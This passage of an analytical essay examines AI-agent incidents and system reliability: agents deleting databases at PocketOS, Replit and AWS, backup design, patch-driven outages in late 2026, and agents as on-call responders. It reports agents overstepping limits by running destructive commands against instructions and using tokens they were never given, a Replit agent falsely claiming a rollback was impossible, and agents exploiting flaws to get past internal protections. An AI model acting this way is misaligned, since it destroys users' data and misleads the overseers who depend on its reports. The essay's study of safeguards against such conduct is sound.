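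Some later retellings get important details wrong. In *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, Tom Smith (2026) writes that the agent found an Amazon key, deleted the database and then looked for the backups. Crane and Abdelwahab, who disagree about much else, both describe a Railway token and one command. In their version the agent never had to look for the backups, so a safeguard that watched for attempts to delete backups might not have been triggered.

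When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane calls this a confession, but a model's later explanation of an action is weak evidence of what caused it. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but it carried out the deletion anyway. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the service receiving the command must enforce the restrictions.

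### Data that only seemed lost

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database even though he had told it to make no further changes. It then told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked.

A false report of this kind can turn a recoverable loss into a permanent one if the owner gives up or starts rebuilding on the storage that still holds the old data. Railway's dashboard had a similar effect at PocketOS. The backups looked unavailable, so Crane went back to data from three months earlier. After a deletion, the owner should ask the storage provider what still exists before believing the agent's report or overwriting anything.

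The opposite mistake, trusting a backup that then fails, seems to have delayed a Swedish reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found that a person had deleted the finished edit and that no AI was involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). TV4's programme director said that a backup had failed. Before the investigation, in October 2026, the newspaper Aftonbladet had reported that an AI agent deleted the edit after the production company gave the agent access to a server. That report relied on unnamed sources, as *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) noted at the time.

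TV4 conducted the investigation itself, but it identified a specific cause, and nobody has backed the original story under their own name. The raw footage survived, so the producers can edit the series again, but the premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027.

### When a backup protects

A company loses data for good only if something destroys the original and the backup then turns out to be unusable:

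chance of permanent loss = chance that the original is destroyed × chance that the backup is then unusable

The second factor depends on what destroyed the original. A copy in the same volume protects well against a damaged file, but it is always unusable if somebody deletes the volume. As an invented example, suppose an agent has a 1% chance of deleting the database each year, and that restoring fails 20% of the time with an untested backup and 1% of the time with a tested one.

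| Backup | Chance of permanent loss per year |
|---|---|
| In the same volume, tested | 1% |
| Elsewhere, but half of the deletions reach it too, tested | 0.5% |
| Out of the agent's reach, never tested | 0.2% |
| Out of the agent's reach, tested | 0.01% |

A backup therefore protects against an agent only if the agent can't destroy it and someone has shown that it can be restored. A second backup in the same volume would add no protection. Similarly, a second reviewer adds little if they have read the same outdated comment as the first.

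The PocketOS case supports both conditions. No customer's token gave access to the off-site copies. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover anything. Its engineers may well have prepared for a data-centre fire but never rehearsed restoring one customer's volume after a valid delete command.

An agent can also reach more than its developers meant to give it. The agent at PocketOS used a token that nobody had given it for the task. To find out whether its backups are safe, a company should start by checking what every password and token stored on the agent's machine can do. In the five-agent software team, the deployer needs permission to read old versions so it can restore them, and it could also have permission to save new ones. It doesn't need permission to delete or overwrite saved versions, and no token it might find should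 have that permission either.

Railway responded by delaying more deletions. It already kept volumes for 48 hours after a user deleted them on its website, but it carried out deletion commands from programs immediately. It now waits 48 hours in both cases, and also before deleting backups. This would have been enough for PocketOS, whose founder noticed within minutes. It helps less with data that people rarely look at. If an agent deletes an archive at five on a Friday afternoon, the 48 hours end before anyone is back at work. The delay also doesn't protect data if the token used to delete it can cut the delay short.

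A copy with the same provider may not be separate enough either. In 2024, in a case that didn't involve AI agents, Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of an Australian fund worth $124 billion. The fund had copies in more than one region, but they didn't protect it from the deletion. A backup with another company saved the data, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024). In May 2026, less than a month after the PocketOS deletion, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account and took Railway offline. A customer whose only backups were with Railway might have had to wait until the problem was fixed to use them.

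Someone has to pay to store separate backups, keep them recent and test them, and customers' data could also leak from the second copy. A small firm may decide that a daily copy is good enough. It would then lose at most a day of bookings, instead of three months.

### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, several large American organisations had outages within a week. The systems that failed were ordinary networks and software, not AI agents. AI was relevant because models had become very good at finding security flaws, and organisations were hurrying to fix these flaws before attackers with similar models could exploit them.

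There were far more repairs than usual. Microsoft's monthly update for October fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

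Several people with different degrees of knowledge have said that these repairs caused the outages. Three unnamed sources told The Washington Sun that bank executives and the National Security Agency (NSA) had given Congress this explanation. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, also connected the outages to patching "on much larger scale" than before (Deutscher, 2026, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*). A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the outages at the NSA and the banks. On 24 November, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, publicly blamed his bank's glitches on rapid patching in response to AI (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*).

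For several of the outages, the organisation's own explanation is different:

| Organisation | Its own explanation | Who blames security patches |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12 November | A defect from July, exposed by heavy load | Only people speaking about the outages in general |
| Federal Aviation Administration, 13 November | A router problem and a flood of network traffic | Only people speaking about the outages in general |
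| United Airlines, 16 November | A technology problem | Only people speaking about the outages in general |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | An internal software bug | Senator Warner's team |
| Bank of America, the same week | Rapid patching | Its own chief executive |
| NSA, 17 November | No cause given | Senator Warner's team |

Bank of America is the clearest case of a hurried security fix causing a failure, because the head of the bank gave that explanation under his own name. But a bank has some reason to prefer it, since a hurried fix sounds better than careless testing. The aviation outage, which led to more than 12,000 cancelled flights, is the hardest to blame on security patches. The transport secretary, Sean Duffy, told senators that a router error and poor network monitoring had contributed to it, according to Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground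 Stop*.

The fact-checking site Crosscheck rated the Washington Sun's claim misleading in *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026), because the official explanations contradicted it. But JPMorgan Chase's explanation, "an internal software bug", does not necessarily contradict the claim, since a patch could have introduced the bug. Crosscheck also published its rating six days before Moynihan spoke, so the rating could not reflect what he said.

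The outages may not need a common explanation. According to *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026), Downdetector, a site where people report problems, received nearly six million American reports in the week to 16 November, the most in a year. But the preceding 30 days had only three major outages, compared with a typical five. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the incidents had very little in common. But David Woods, whose work on brittleness came up earlier, saw a common weakness and complained that organisations were cutting out tests and cross-checks to go faster.

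#### How Microsoft's servers failed together

Microsoft's outage lasted nearly a day and, according to Deutscher, left 450 million people without email. Microsoft's incident report (2026) says a hidden defect in Windows made the email service's gateway servers stop responding under load. The load was high because planned maintenance had taken some servers out of use, the company had shifted traffic from its Teams service to these gateways, and it was the busiest time of day in North America. Microsoft says the servers could normally have handled all three together.

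Microsoft introduced the defect in a July fix, and the maintenance had reduced capacity by 14%, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026). So a repair contributed to this outage, but the rush of patches in the autumn came too late to have introduced the defect.

Taking away 14% of the servers raises the load on the others by about 16%. When servers then began to fail, the system automatically sent their traffic elsewhere. This is the right response if one server has a broken part, but it is harmful if the remaining servers have the same defect and are failing because of load. If four servers in five stop, the fifth has to handle five times its usual traffic. More than 80% of the affected gateway servers failed. The rule that shut down both computers on Ariane 5 had the same weakness, because it made sense only if the other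 computer was healthy.

#### Patch now or test first?

Outages would probably have become more common even if nobody had hurried. Suppose each patch has a 0.1% chance of breaking something important. The chance of at least one breakage is about 16% with 170 patches and about 75% with 1,400. These numbers are invented, and no company installs every fix that Microsoft makes, but they show that making more repairs leads to more breakages even if each repair is made just as carefully. Having less time to test each one raises the risk further.

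Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that delaying patches may do more harm than the outages that rapid patching causes. He compared rapid patching to closing a cracked bridge, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse. He expects the number of newly found flaws to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems, so he regards the outages as part of a necessary phase.

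Whether he is right about a particular flaw depends on four quantities. Let q be the chance that an untested patch causes an outage that testing would have prevented, and O the cost of that outage. Let a be the chance per day that an attacker uses the flaw, B the cost of the break-in, and t the number of days that testing takes. Patching immediately is cheaper on average if

q·O < t·a·B

Suppose an untested patch has a 1% chance of causing an outage that would cost a company $2 million, for an average cost of $20,000. Testing the patch takes a week, and a break-in would cost $20 million. If the flaw is in a public website and attackers have a 0.1% chance of using it each day, waiting a week costs $140,000 on average, so the company should patch at once. If the flaw is in an internal system and the chance is 0.01% a day, waiting costs $14,000 on average, and the company should test first.

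A company that treats all AI-found flaws as equally urgent will therefore take unnecessary risks with its internal systems. The formula also leaves out a middle option, staged release, which catches patches that fail quickly. A staged release would still have missed the defect in Microsoft's gateways, because that defect did no harm for months.

A company can sometimes protect itself without rushing out a patch, by disconnecting the affected system or switching off the flawed feature while its staff test the repair. This causes a small outage, but at a time the company chooses.

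### Agents as first responders

If people can't keep up with repairs, companies could hand more of them to agents. At most software companies, engineers take turns being on call, so an automatic alert can wake them at any hour. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that agents should take over this duty and call a person only when they can't solve a problem themselves.

Tane argues that companies set their alarms to go off rarely because false alarms wake engineers. They therefore ignore weak signals, such as a page that loads 3% more slowly than last week, and some of these problems grow into outages. An agent can look into every weak signal. Tane proposes that it investigate several explanations in parallel, close the false alarms and record its reasons. For real problems, it should write a fix and attach the evidence, so an engineer only has to approve or reject it. The agent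 would also check every planned change for ways it might harm the live system.

Tane is building a company on this idea, so he has an interest in it, but parts of it already work. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes getting a message at ten in the evening because 44 tests on a new service weren't running. He asked Claude, which found that the tests had disappeared that morning when somebody turned on an optional feature. This is one example from the company that sells Claude, and it concerns the systems that build and test code, where a wrong answer does less harm than on a live service.

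Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, expects agents to solve many incidents (*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, 2026). But he objects that they are probably the most complex software anyone has built, and that companies would be using them to control other complex software. He concedes that this complexity is useful, because under Ashby's law a controller must be complex enough to match the range of situations it handles, which is why a simple script can't do an engineer's job. But a complex controller is also harder for people to understand when it goes wrong.

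He fears an incident in which agents meet a problem that is too hard for them and try to fix it themselves instead of calling a person. Their attempts make things worse. When people get involved, they have to understand both the original problem and everything the agents have changed since. The agents may still be making changes while the people work.

In the PocketOS deletion, the agent ran into a mismatched credential and deleted a volume instead of asking for help. The problem was trivial, and it was a good moment to ask. Tane would presumably answer that a good agent knows when to ask for help, but this agent didn't. Abdelwahab writes that a person who notices a mistake usually stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse. Railway has a reason to blame the agent instead of its own software, but Crane's account fits Abdelwahab's description.

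In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption to an AWS service two months earlier. Engineers had let it make changes, and it had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that this was user error, not AI error, because an engineer had broader permissions than intended, and that any tool could have caused the same problem. Narrower permissions would have prevented the interruption, as they would have at PocketOS. But permissions matter more when a tool may choose a drastic repair that its user didn't have in mind.

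Better models might not remove this risk. Hochstein thinks that more capable agents will be harder to predict. He points to an incident in which OpenAI's agents used previously unknown security flaws to get past internal protections while pursuing their task. The agents were competent, but they did something no sensible colleague would have done. The incident shows that capable agents can act unexpectedly, but not that they will do so more often as models improve. A more capable model could also be better at recognising which actions its user would object to.

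#### Do safety mechanisms cause the worst failures?

Hochstein's objection builds on a conjecture he published in 2017 that serious incidents in reliable systems often involve unexpected behaviour by the parts meant to keep them reliable. One of his examples is the Boeing 737 MAX, where software intended to stop the nose from rising too far forced it down because of a false sensor reading. Perrow used the Fermi reactor to make a similar point about safety devices. The conjecture also fits the spare copies of a program that helped to start the AWS outage of October 2025, and Microsoft's automatic redistribution of traffic.

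Safety mechanisms do cause failures, as these examples show, but a mechanism can cause most of a system's outages and still make the system much more reliable. Suppose a system would have 100 outages a year without protection, and a safety mechanism prevents 98 of them but causes three new ones. The system now has five outages a year, three of them caused by the mechanism. Most of the incident reports will involve the mechanism, but removing it would raise the number of outages to 100 a year. The more reliable a system is, the more its remaining failures tend to come from its protections, because they have prevented most of the others.

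The conjecture could therefore be true of AI responders without being a reason to reject them. Whether to use them depends on how many incidents they prevent or shorten, how many they cause or prolong, and how bad those incidents are.

Suppose an engineer needs an hour to resolve an average incident. An agent resolves 85% of incidents in five minutes. In another 12%, it gives up after five minutes and calls an engineer, who then needs the usual hour. In the remaining 3%, it makes the problem worse, and the outage lasts ten hours. The average incident now takes 30 minutes instead of 60, but 60% of the remaining downtime comes from the incidents that the agent made worse. If it made more than about 8% of incidents worse, total downtime would be higher than without the agent.

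The average also hides a change that Woods would recognise, in which performance improves on most days but a larger share of failures are big. A company that loses little from several short interruptions but could go bankrupt after one long one might sensibly prefer the engineer, even if the agent has the better average.

#### How often do repairs do harm?

Benchmarks of incident repair don't yet show how often agents' repairs cause further damage, partly because the usual score is the share of incidents that an agent resolves. An agent that stops and calls a person gets the same score as one that deletes the database. That difference matters more than a few points of success when deciding whether to let an agent act alone. In IBM's *ITBench* (2025), agents resolved fewer than one in seven simulated faults in running software, but models have improved so much since then that the figure is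 a poor guide to current agents.

Sun and colleagues counted harmful repairs when they tested Dittany. It fixed far more tasks than it broke, but it still broke about one in twelve of those that had succeeded without it. The tasks were jobs such as trip planning and stock analysis, so the rate doesn't carry over to outages.

Tane suggests that companies test an agent themselves by giving it read access to their records, letting it comment on their noisiest alarm for two weeks and counting how often the engineers concluded anything that it had missed. This trial is cheap and safe, and it would show whether the agent misreads the evidence. But an agent with only read access can't make repairs, so the trial doesn't test whether its repairs would cause damage. The noisiest alarm also produces mostly false alarms, whereas Hochstein is worried about the rare incident that is too hard for the agent.

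In a closer test, engineers would inject faults that the agent has no permitted way to fix into a copy of the system, and see whether the agent stops. If it does no harm in 60 such trials, the company could say with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that it does harm in fewer than 5% of cases like those, which is below the 8% in the invented example. The result would cover only the kinds of fault that somebody thought of.

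#### What to let an agent repair

Tane and Hochstein disagree less than their titles suggest. In most of Tane's essay, the agent proposes a fix and a person approves it, while the bad incident Hochstein describes requires agents that can act without approval. The risk of such an incident therefore depends largely on what a company lets its agents do on their own.

It seems reasonable to let an agent restart a stuck program or return to the previous version without asking, because both are easy to reverse and engineers can rehearse them. Deleting storage, changing access rights and moving large amounts of traffic should need a person's approval, though approval doesn't guarantee that the action is safe. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that people who approve patches see a recommendation but not the systems the patch affects. An engineer who has just woken up may have the same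 problem.

A limit on attempts addresses Hochstein's scenario more directly. If an agent's first repair doesn't work within a few minutes, the agent could undo it and call an engineer, who would then find the original problem without five layers of changes on top. The limit will sometimes wake an engineer when a second attempt would have worked. The engineer also needs a complete log of the agent's actions that the agent can't edit.

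Finally, people need a way to stop the agents before they start their own repairs. Withdrawing the agents' access to the live system is more dependable than telling them to stop, since the agents at PocketOS and Replit both acted against instructions. The control has to work during an outage, so it shouldn't depend on the failed system or the agents.
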